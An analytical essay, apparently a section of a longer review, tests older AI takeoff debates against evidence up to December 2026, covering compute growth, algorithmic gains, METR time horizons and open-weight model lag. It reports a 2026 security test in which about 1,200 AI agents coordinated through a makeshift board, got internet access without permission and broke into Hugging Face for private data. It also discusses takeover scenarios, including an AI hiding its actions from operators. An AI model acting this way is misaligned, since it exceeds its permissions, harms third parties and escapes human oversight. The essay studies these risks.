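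The compute in individual training runs has grown more steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. This is a doubling about every six months, close to the rate that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives for 2012 to 2020. At the 2024 estimate's rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost five years, compared with less than three on OpenAI's trend.

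The claim that spending would rise by orders of magnitude once a method worked is *borne out* at both dates. Anyone judging by the stall after 2018 would have expected a much smaller rise. Bostrom's faster version, in which a project reaches human level and then grows by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, is *not yet tested*. It has become less plausible for the leading companies, because they would be starting from some of the largest investments in history. A small project with an unusually efficient algorithm could still grow this way until it ran into the same limits.

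Carey had also calculated when training would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for the first 18 years of life. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the 2018 trend would have reached within 3.5 years. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 4.1 times a year, training runs would have reached that level in the autumn of 2025. The estimates range from 200 to 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> petaflop/s-days, so this is a very loose guide, but it suggests that broad AI arrived with compute much closer to the usual brain estimates than to that of an old desktop.

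### Algorithms that work best at large scale

In their argument, Yudkowsky and Hanson treat algorithms and computing power as separate causes of progress, one of which must matter more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

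In one set of experiments, researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method that adjusts the model during training. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes tested, including the move to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network commonly used for language before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlapped.

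They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a factor of 352 for an early transformer design. In 2022 DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which increased efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

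With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the new rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both give much smaller gains in small training runs. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, tiny by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone would have delivered in ten years.

These are long extrapolations. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one at the scale of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. They did not test improvements in data, their study stops before reasoning models, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. But the measured gap between 8 and 29 does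 not depend on the extrapolation, and it shows that the value of an algorithm can depend on the size of the computer.

This suggests that the 2023 ruling against Yudkowsky was right about small projects but understated the importance of algorithms. A team with a basement computer would have gained little from the transformer and might not have noticed its importance. A company with a large data centre would have needed hundreds of times more compute to get the same result with LSTMs as with transformers. The share of progress that came from algorithms therefore depends on how much compute a project has.

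The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The series appears to improve algorithmically by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers and so shows no improvement relative to them.

If most large algorithmic gains depend on scale, a limit on computing power would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. But a new algorithm that depends on scale is unusually valuable to a company that already has many chips, because the company can switch them to the better method without buying more.

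### Twenty million AI researchers

A developer that uses a lot of compute to train a model can then use the same chips to run many copies of it. By a rule of thumb OpenAI used in 2018, training a model on a piece of data takes about three times as much computation as running the trained model on it. Suppose a company trains a language model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 150 billion a day. The same chips could in principle generate 450 billion tokens a day with the trained model. In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when a model generates one token at a time.

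Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, and estimate that the company could run 20 million AI researchers. They divide 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day by 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day, which is the average number of tokens models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

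The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, since the first systems to reach a new level often need a lot. The benchmark runs also measure how much the models wrote in the time available, not how much they would have to write to do an expert's work. And OpenAI uses its chips to serve customers, so it would have to give up most of that business to run all 20 million.

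Even so, the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If a day's research took 1,000 times as many tokens as the central estimate, OpenAI could still run 20,000 AI researchers, while leading companies employ thousands of people. The AI workforce would shrink to about the size of the human one only if research took another ten times as many tokens.

The workforce could then grow without new chips. If the cost of running expert-level AI fell 9-fold a year, the lower of the rates above, the same hardware could support 100 times as many researchers after about two years. At 900-fold a year, it would take eight months. As Chan and colleagues note, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Progress would also depend on compute for experiments and on r, so many more researchers would not necessarily make it much faster.

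Developers can run many copies of a trained model at once. AI Impacts described an alternative in which the first broadly capable AI systems would remain rare, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by the end of 2025. This part of the mass-copying argument is *borne out* at both dates. The claim that a company could suddenly add millions of expert researchers is *not yet tested*, because no model can yet do all of an expert researcher's work.

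Muehlhauser and Bostrom also expected AI copies to communicate and coordinate better than people. Chan and colleagues describe an early example from a 2026 OpenAI security test. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information.

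## Sudden jumps or gradual change

A compute overhang was one of several reasons to expect AI to go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little in between. Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", from February 2018, argues against all of them at once:

1. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one.
2. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will therefore build a slightly worse one.
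3. The slightly worse one will change the world almost as much.
4. The most capable AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Hardly anyone disputes step 2, so the argument depends on step 3. Christiano thought the history of technology supported it, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. His name for his view, "slow takeoff", is slightly misleading because he expected AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents did. They expected weaker systems to do little and most of the change to come with the strongest one.

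Christiano counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. Successive years of 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% growth would count as slow, because they slightly more than double output. Four years of 3% growth followed by a year of 100% growth would not. He expected AI that could produce 100% annual growth to arrive years, rather than months or decades, after AI that could produce 50%.

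Even a gradual takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Scott Alexander's post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

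### Chimpanzees and other reasons for a jump

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Their brains have nearly the same design, but only humans have been to the Moon. If the slightly worse AI in step 3 is like a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless, and the next version will seem like a sudden jump.

He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science came as a side effect. Abilities often change abruptly when they are not being optimised. AI developers try to make every version useful, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should be far more useful than a real one.

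Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021 and thought this missed the point. Evolution had selected human ancestors for skills such as chipping flint handaxes, and a fairly small change to their brains was enough to let humans build nuclear power plants. He argued that such changes evidently exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might stumble on one. He also rejected step 3 in general. If having almost all of the right ideas brought even a tenth of the reward, he argued, Amazon should have had a forerunner that is now worth a tenth as much, and he could not think of one. An almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only about an hour earlier, and it produced hardly any power.

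Yudkowsky is right that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in ability. But one example from evolution is weak evidence of how often this happens, and Christiano gave a good reason to expect it less often when engineers are aiming for usefulness. The Amazon example is also weaker than it seems, because online shopping as a whole grew steadily for decades, even though one company ended up with most of the reward.

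Christiano and AI Impacts each discussed several other reasons for a jump, and their lists overlap. These are the main ones:

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single missing insight turns weak AI into general AI | Most technologies improve through many small insights | Transformers and reasoning models were large steps, but developers took years to exploit them |
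| Ability takes off once AI is general enough | AI will become general while it is still weak | GPT-3 was already broad in 2020, and its successors have improved for six years |
| AI starts improving itself | A weaker AI will do this first, more slowly | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| Software can spread around the world in a day | So can weaker software | Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT long before AI could do a researcher's job |
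| AI lacks one essential skill until late, and is superhuman at the rest by then | People can supply the missing skill in the meantime | Models excel at tasks a computer can check, but their judgment is still weaker than people's |

The last of these has become more plausible since 2018. An AI that is far better than people at programming and mathematics but poor at choosing research projects still needs people. If a small improvement in its judgment then let it work alone, its effect on research could rise sharply without a jump in any benchmark score.

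### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts also searched history for discontinuities, meaning single steps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten events clearly worth more than a hundred years of progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at far higher temperatures than earlier superconductors.

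About a third of the trends that AI Impacts examined contained one of these very large jumps, or roughly one for every thousand years of data. Both figures probably overstate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the group picked many of the trends after hearing that they had jumped. This supports Christiano's starting assumption that progress is usually gradual.

A jump on a measure can also have little effect. The steamship *Great Eastern* was on the list because it was much larger than any earlier ship, but it failed commercially as a passenger liner.

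Jumps are usually measured in years of earlier progress, which sets a very high bar in a field that is already moving quickly. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as it did for several years, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. For a jump that large, the successor to a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to do tasks of about 145,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work. A two-year jump would go from tasks of one working day to tasks of two working weeks. That would be too small for AI Impacts' list, but it would leave governments and safety researchers very little time to react.

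### Epoch's four measures

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in April 2026 using four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that combined several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To avoid favoring a curve just for being flexible, they fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added another data point and repeated the test.

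The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that do not. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

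Several of the steadily steepening curves predicted the data nearly as well as a line with a single bend, so Epoch could not say whether progress had changed pace once or was still accelerating. A single change would suggest that developers found a better method, while continued acceleration would be closer to what a feedback loop would produce. The measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

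The higher starting level is the closest thing to a jump in these data, and Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough estimate of its size. The best score rose from 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 132 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, or about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024. At the old pace, the best score would have reached 142 around the end of 2025, so o1 was about a year early. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but errors of that size could not plausibly hide a ten-year jump.

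### The time horizon series

METR's series is easier to interpret because it uses hours. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

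GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. Its results varied by task. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks it had more than doubled, which she described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a further rise by the autumn:

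| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The doubling time has shortened as well. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the longer history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought much larger training runs might produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but they brought no very large jumps. According to Faisal, the doubling time in METR's November 2026 update was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. After an earlier update, *METR Time Horizons* put the horizon's growth at about 10-fold a year, up from 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

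These figures show fast growth that has become somewhat faster, without a sudden leap, but the scale behind them may be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range around the time the first reasoning models appeared, so part of the acceleration in late 2024 may come from the scale. This unevenness can't explain the growth in 2026, which happened far above 30 minutes.

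The human times are uncertain too, since some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The trend is therefore more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

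The largest doubt is about what the tasks leave out. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a program can score, and the people it times know as little about the surrounding project as a new employee would. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

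*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. Extending METR's series gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

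A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the difference between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. Employees give an AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which holds down its success rate, and some of the work may be impossible for anyone. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation from another index, not a METR measurement. Still, if AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, that is further evidence against a jump so far.

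### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and on some measures it was far better than expected for its date. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. One commenter converted these scores into time horizons of 34 hours and 6 hours, and called the increase "a huge discontinuous jump". The commenter had never published the conversion method, because nobody knew the highest score a model could get on the test.

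Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* set out the disagreement that spring. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, but its estimated score on Epoch's public index was on trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks, on which Mythos was especially strong.

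A reader offered a simpler explanation. Both charts used Anthropic's scores, but the second converted them to Epoch's scale so that they could be compared with scores for OpenAI's and Google's models. If so, one side was comparing Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models, and the other was comparing it with earlier models from the whole field. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and catching up with them is not a jump in what AI can do.

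The estimated acceleration also depended on when the new trend was assumed to start. Anthropic calculated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the trend started with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it started with Opus 4.6, though the second figure depended almost entirely on Mythos. Even at the higher rate, two months would bring less than nine months of progress at the earlier pace, so Mythos would have arrived about half a year ahead of the earlier trend.

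METR's series could not settle the matter. Todd expected a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task was 30 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos's predecessor, Opus 4.6, already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a jump to 40 hours would have fallen within it.

Todd thought Mythos was probably a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The evidence from the autumn fits a lasting change of pace better, since METR's estimate of the speedup almost matches Anthropic's lower figure from the spring, and the estimate's plausible range excludes the higher figure. Mythos now looks like an early point on a steeper trend,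 though it may have been somewhat above that trend.

### Whether a change of slope favours either side

Christiano expected progress to speed up over several years as AI contributed more and more to its own improvement. The data from 2024 to 2026 look like that, with a steeper trend rather than a sudden jump. However, the first increase in slope came from reasoning models, and AI's help with research probably contributed little to it.

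Yudkowsky's position in 2021 is also compatible with a straight line on a benchmark. He wrote that, whatever happened, people would be able to find some quantity that had changed smoothly. He expected the abrupt change to come when a system crossed a threshold, such as becoming able to hide all of its actions from its operators instead of 95% of them.

The evidence slightly favours Christiano. Suppose his supporters would have given a 70% chance to several years of gently accelerating progress, without any jump worth more than a year's usual progress, and Yudkowsky's supporters 50%. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, so a reader who began at even odds would now put 58% on Christiano's view.

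The original foom scenario allowed at most months between unimpressive AI and superintelligence. AI that is impressive but not superintelligent has now existed for years, so the scenario is *contradicted* both at the end of 2025 and in December 2026, at least for the kind of AI that companies are building. Christiano's claim that a series of weaker but useful systems would come first is *borne out* at both dates. A jump during the final step to superintelligence is *not yet tested*.

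Some individual abilities have jumped. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, rose from 7.8% to almost 100% between early July and early September 2026. But a score bounded between 0% and 100% exaggerates sudden change. A model that needs to discover five rules to win a game may get no credit for discovering three, then win once it can reliably find all five. A technology's effects can have similar thresholds, which is why Christiano tried to define takeoff by its effect on the world.

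### Why the output test has no result

World output has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast. Growth was nowhere near that in 2025 or 2026, so there is no sign yet of either a four-year or a one-year doubling. If growth rose to 19% in January 2027 and stayed there, output would double by the end of 2030.

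AI companies are growing much faster than the world economy. By Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many new customers.

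Even so, the industry is still small compared with the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Raising growth from 3% to 19% would require about $19 trillion of extra output in the first year. An industry with $100 billion in revenue would have to grow about 200-fold to sell that much, which would take two and a half years at 8-fold growth a year, or about four and a half at 3.2-fold. The comparison is crude because revenue leaves out some of the benefit to customers and the losses of the businesses that AI replaces, but it shows how the test could go from looking hopeless to being nearly met within a few years.

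AI investment is already large by historical standards. The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo implied that AI companies now spend more than $450 billion a year, which would still be less than 0.4% of world output. Spending at that level can raise growth for a year or two while companies build data centres, but it cannot double the world economy unless the resulting AI makes other industries far more productive.

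Output might respond late for two reasons. First, new general-purpose technologies require expensive reorganisation, and growth can even slow while firms pay for it. The steam engine and the electric motor both took decades to transform production. Second, Amdahl's law applies to output too. If AI makes half of what people buy 10 times cheaper to produce, the same resources yield 1.8 times as much overall, and making that half 10,000 times cheaper raises this only to about 2 times as much.

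Christiano's prediction about world output is *not yet tested* at either date. AI revenue and investment have grown before anyone has built AGI, which mildly supports his view because it shows that weaker AI can be very valuable. But this growth doesn't establish whether the world economy will double over four years before it doubles in one.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In December 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that output was the wrong thing to measure. He thought people should care most about the "point of no return", the time when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come well before growth accelerates:

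1. New AI abilities would cause both the acceleration and the point of no return.
2. They need not be the same abilities. Taking power might require hacking or persuasion, while faster growth might require robots and factories.
3. The delays differ too. A new product has to spread through the economy, but a hostile AI only has to defeat the people who could stop it.
4. There is therefore no reason to expect the two events at the same time, and the point of no return may well come first.

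He found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and accelerated strongly only in the nineteenth century. Anyone watching output for signs of a transformation would have noticed one only long after the conquest of the Americas.

The example shows that power can shift without a rise in world output, though Kokotajlo probably put the decisive date too early. In 1700 China and Japan were independent, and Britain had not yet conquered India. Europe's advantage over all three became overwhelming only around the time of the Industrial Revolution, which also raised output.

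Christiano disagreed, replying that developers would turn AI into products much faster than companies had done with earlier technologies. A new system could then raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. The AI industry provides some evidence for this, since Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing over 80% of it in about 15 months. The rest of the economy has been slower. By late 2026 AI could disprove famous conjectures and run long programming projects, but world output was growing at about the same rate as before. Kokotajlo's argument implies such a gap, though an ordinary delay before faster growth would look the same.

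Yudkowsky had a more extreme version of the same objection. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year, without ever passing through 30% or 3,000%, until a superintelligent AI killed everyone in seconds. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. His example was that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay.

If AI progress keeps accelerating, there may be little time left for a four-year doubling of world output. When Cotra extended METR's results, the extrapolation reached superintelligence within a year, well before a four-year doubling that started now would finish. But superintelligence would not necessarily double output quickly, because it would still have to build factories, power plants and robots. AI research could speed up abruptly while the economy took four years to double, which would be a slow takeoff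 by Christiano's definition but a fast one by almost any other. Kokotajlo's claim that AI could become decisive before output moves is also *not yet tested*, but he is right that output alone would be a poor warning sign.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad is a rare case of the two views being stated as probabilities. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, settling the bet in Yudkowsky's favour.

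Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, with a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. By that rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, about covering a large grid with tiles. Both winning systems solved the other five problems but failed on that one. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this version, so the result doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, but it suggests that Christiano underestimated AI by less than the gold medal alone implies.

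The result is better evidence about how soon AI would succeed than about whether progress would be sudden. Yudkowsky estimated the date better, but a slightly worse system did come first. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. They were specialised programs, people had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and they took up to three days on some solutions. A year later the two winning models read the problems in English, finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session, and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold.

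## One project or many

Two companies reached olympiad gold in the same month, July 2025, but leading developers may not always stay that close. In a local takeoff, one project improves so quickly that it soon surpasses the rest of the world combined. In an economy-wide takeoff, many companies improve together by trading, copying and building on each other's work, and none gets very far ahead.

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and Hanson expected an economy-wide one. Both thought an economy with human-level machines would grow very fast.

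In a March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people worried about AI were trying to design systems whose values would not drift. He argued that this might be enough for safety if one system dominated the world, but that if many systems had similar ability, somebody would have to govern all of them, which he thought would be very hard to arrange soon.

### Why one project might pull ahead

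Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence depends mostly on a system's architecture, and good architecture on a few deep insights. He guessed that about ten separated the AI of the time from human level, and that perhaps only one or two were important.
2. A small group could find them. His own institute was raising money to build a seed AI.
3. AI systems with different designs cannot easily use each other's knowledge or improvements.
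4. A system that improves itself therefore keeps its gains, which compound in one place.

For step 3, he pointed out that the AI projects of 2008 had almost nothing in common. Even two AIs with the same design might form different concepts after seeing their first apple, and so in effect think in different languages. He expected sharing to become harder as systems became more sophisticated. He thought improvements to source code would be hard to share too, because an AI can modify its own mind more easily than it can sell the modification to another AI that runs on different code. By 2011 he had softened this view a little, because chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

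### Hanson's case for many small steps

Hanson thought that most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. New technologies also tend to start out in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on whatever works best. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, which would make sharing easier.

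In the 2018 post, Hanson made lumpiness the central issue. If AI advances in a few big lumps, a team that finds one could jump far ahead, but research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small advances. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. Hanson replied that one big lump, like one big earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often big lumps occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

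Hanson also proposed a test using citations. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations among papers has nearly the same shape once you divide by the field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Hanson expected that they would not, but he soon noticed that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how large it is. He thought this unlikely, but it is still a serious problem for the test, because a measure that looks the same in nearly every field may be insensitive to lumpiness.

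Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that a long series of small innovations can still give a large lead to whoever completes it first. In the commenter's example, many of the improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to the largest possible explosion until someone combined them, which raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Hanson returned to the subject in February 2019, after Drexler's report. Drexler was interested in lumpy tasks, which one system does much better than several specialised ones. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that training a single system to do a whole job usually works better than assembling one from parts. Hanson compared this with a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms keep work in-house if it needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars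 don't expect unregulated firms to become enormous.

Shah's objection has held up well, since one general model now does work that Drexler expected to be split among many services. But several companies sell such models, so the difficulty of splitting up the work has not given any of them a monopoly.

### A leader that keeps its secrets

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that one project could win even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. He took Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued as follows:

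1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (under four months) should be enough.
3. A project can build such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones.
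4. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research, so the leader can keep its secrets for long enough.

He put the chance of a decisive lead at 30% or more, given this kind of takeoff. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early on, using public research while withholding their own. For step 4, he noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

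Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, which puts the rival a year behind. If public research then speeds up so that both gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secrets.

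If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in time stays constant, just as two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway stay the same number of seconds apart. If most ideas are public, the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo had already assumed that faster progress shortens the lead a conqueror needs, so he could not also assume that the actual lead would stay the same.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if something like 30% of the important research took place inside one company when the takeoff began. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that gains control of its government through lobbying and activism, so it would not need an army.

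### Shared designs and expensive computers

Hanson claimed that AI designs would converge and become easier to share, while Yudkowsky claimed that improvements would stay where they were made. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most use the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives several examples of how easily developers reuse what one network has learned. They can adapt a language model to handle images, build new applications on an older model's internal representations, or even average the weights of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible mixture of both. At the end of 2025 and in December 2026, Hanson's claim is *borne out* and Yudkowsky's is *contradicted*.

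The record is less favourable to Hanson's claim that progress comes mainly from small innovations. The 2023 post supports him, citing Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain in training efficiency to two advances, the transformer and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The claim's rating is *mixed* at both dates.

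But neither of those two large advances gave its inventors a lasting lead. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. A big discovery helps one project pull ahead only if the project can keep it secret or nobody else can afford to use it.

Cost now excludes most potential competitors. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a basement project cannot train a leading model, whatever insights it has. But it can run an equally capable model after a delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

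The field is also much narrower than the broad economy Hanson had in mind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Chips matter even to companies with excellent models. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

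Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would build the leading AI is *contradicted* at both dates for existing systems. The evidence for Hanson's expectation that progress would be spread across the world is *mixed*, because there are several strong competitors but a handful of companies do most of the expensive work.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. The time they take to match the best closed models shows how quickly leading abilities reach everyone else. If improvements stayed inside the project that made them, this delay should keep growing.

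For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

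The delay is longer in some areas. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking and other cybersecurity skills in mid-2026, and Epoch tested them again in October.

| What the models were compared on | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
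| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

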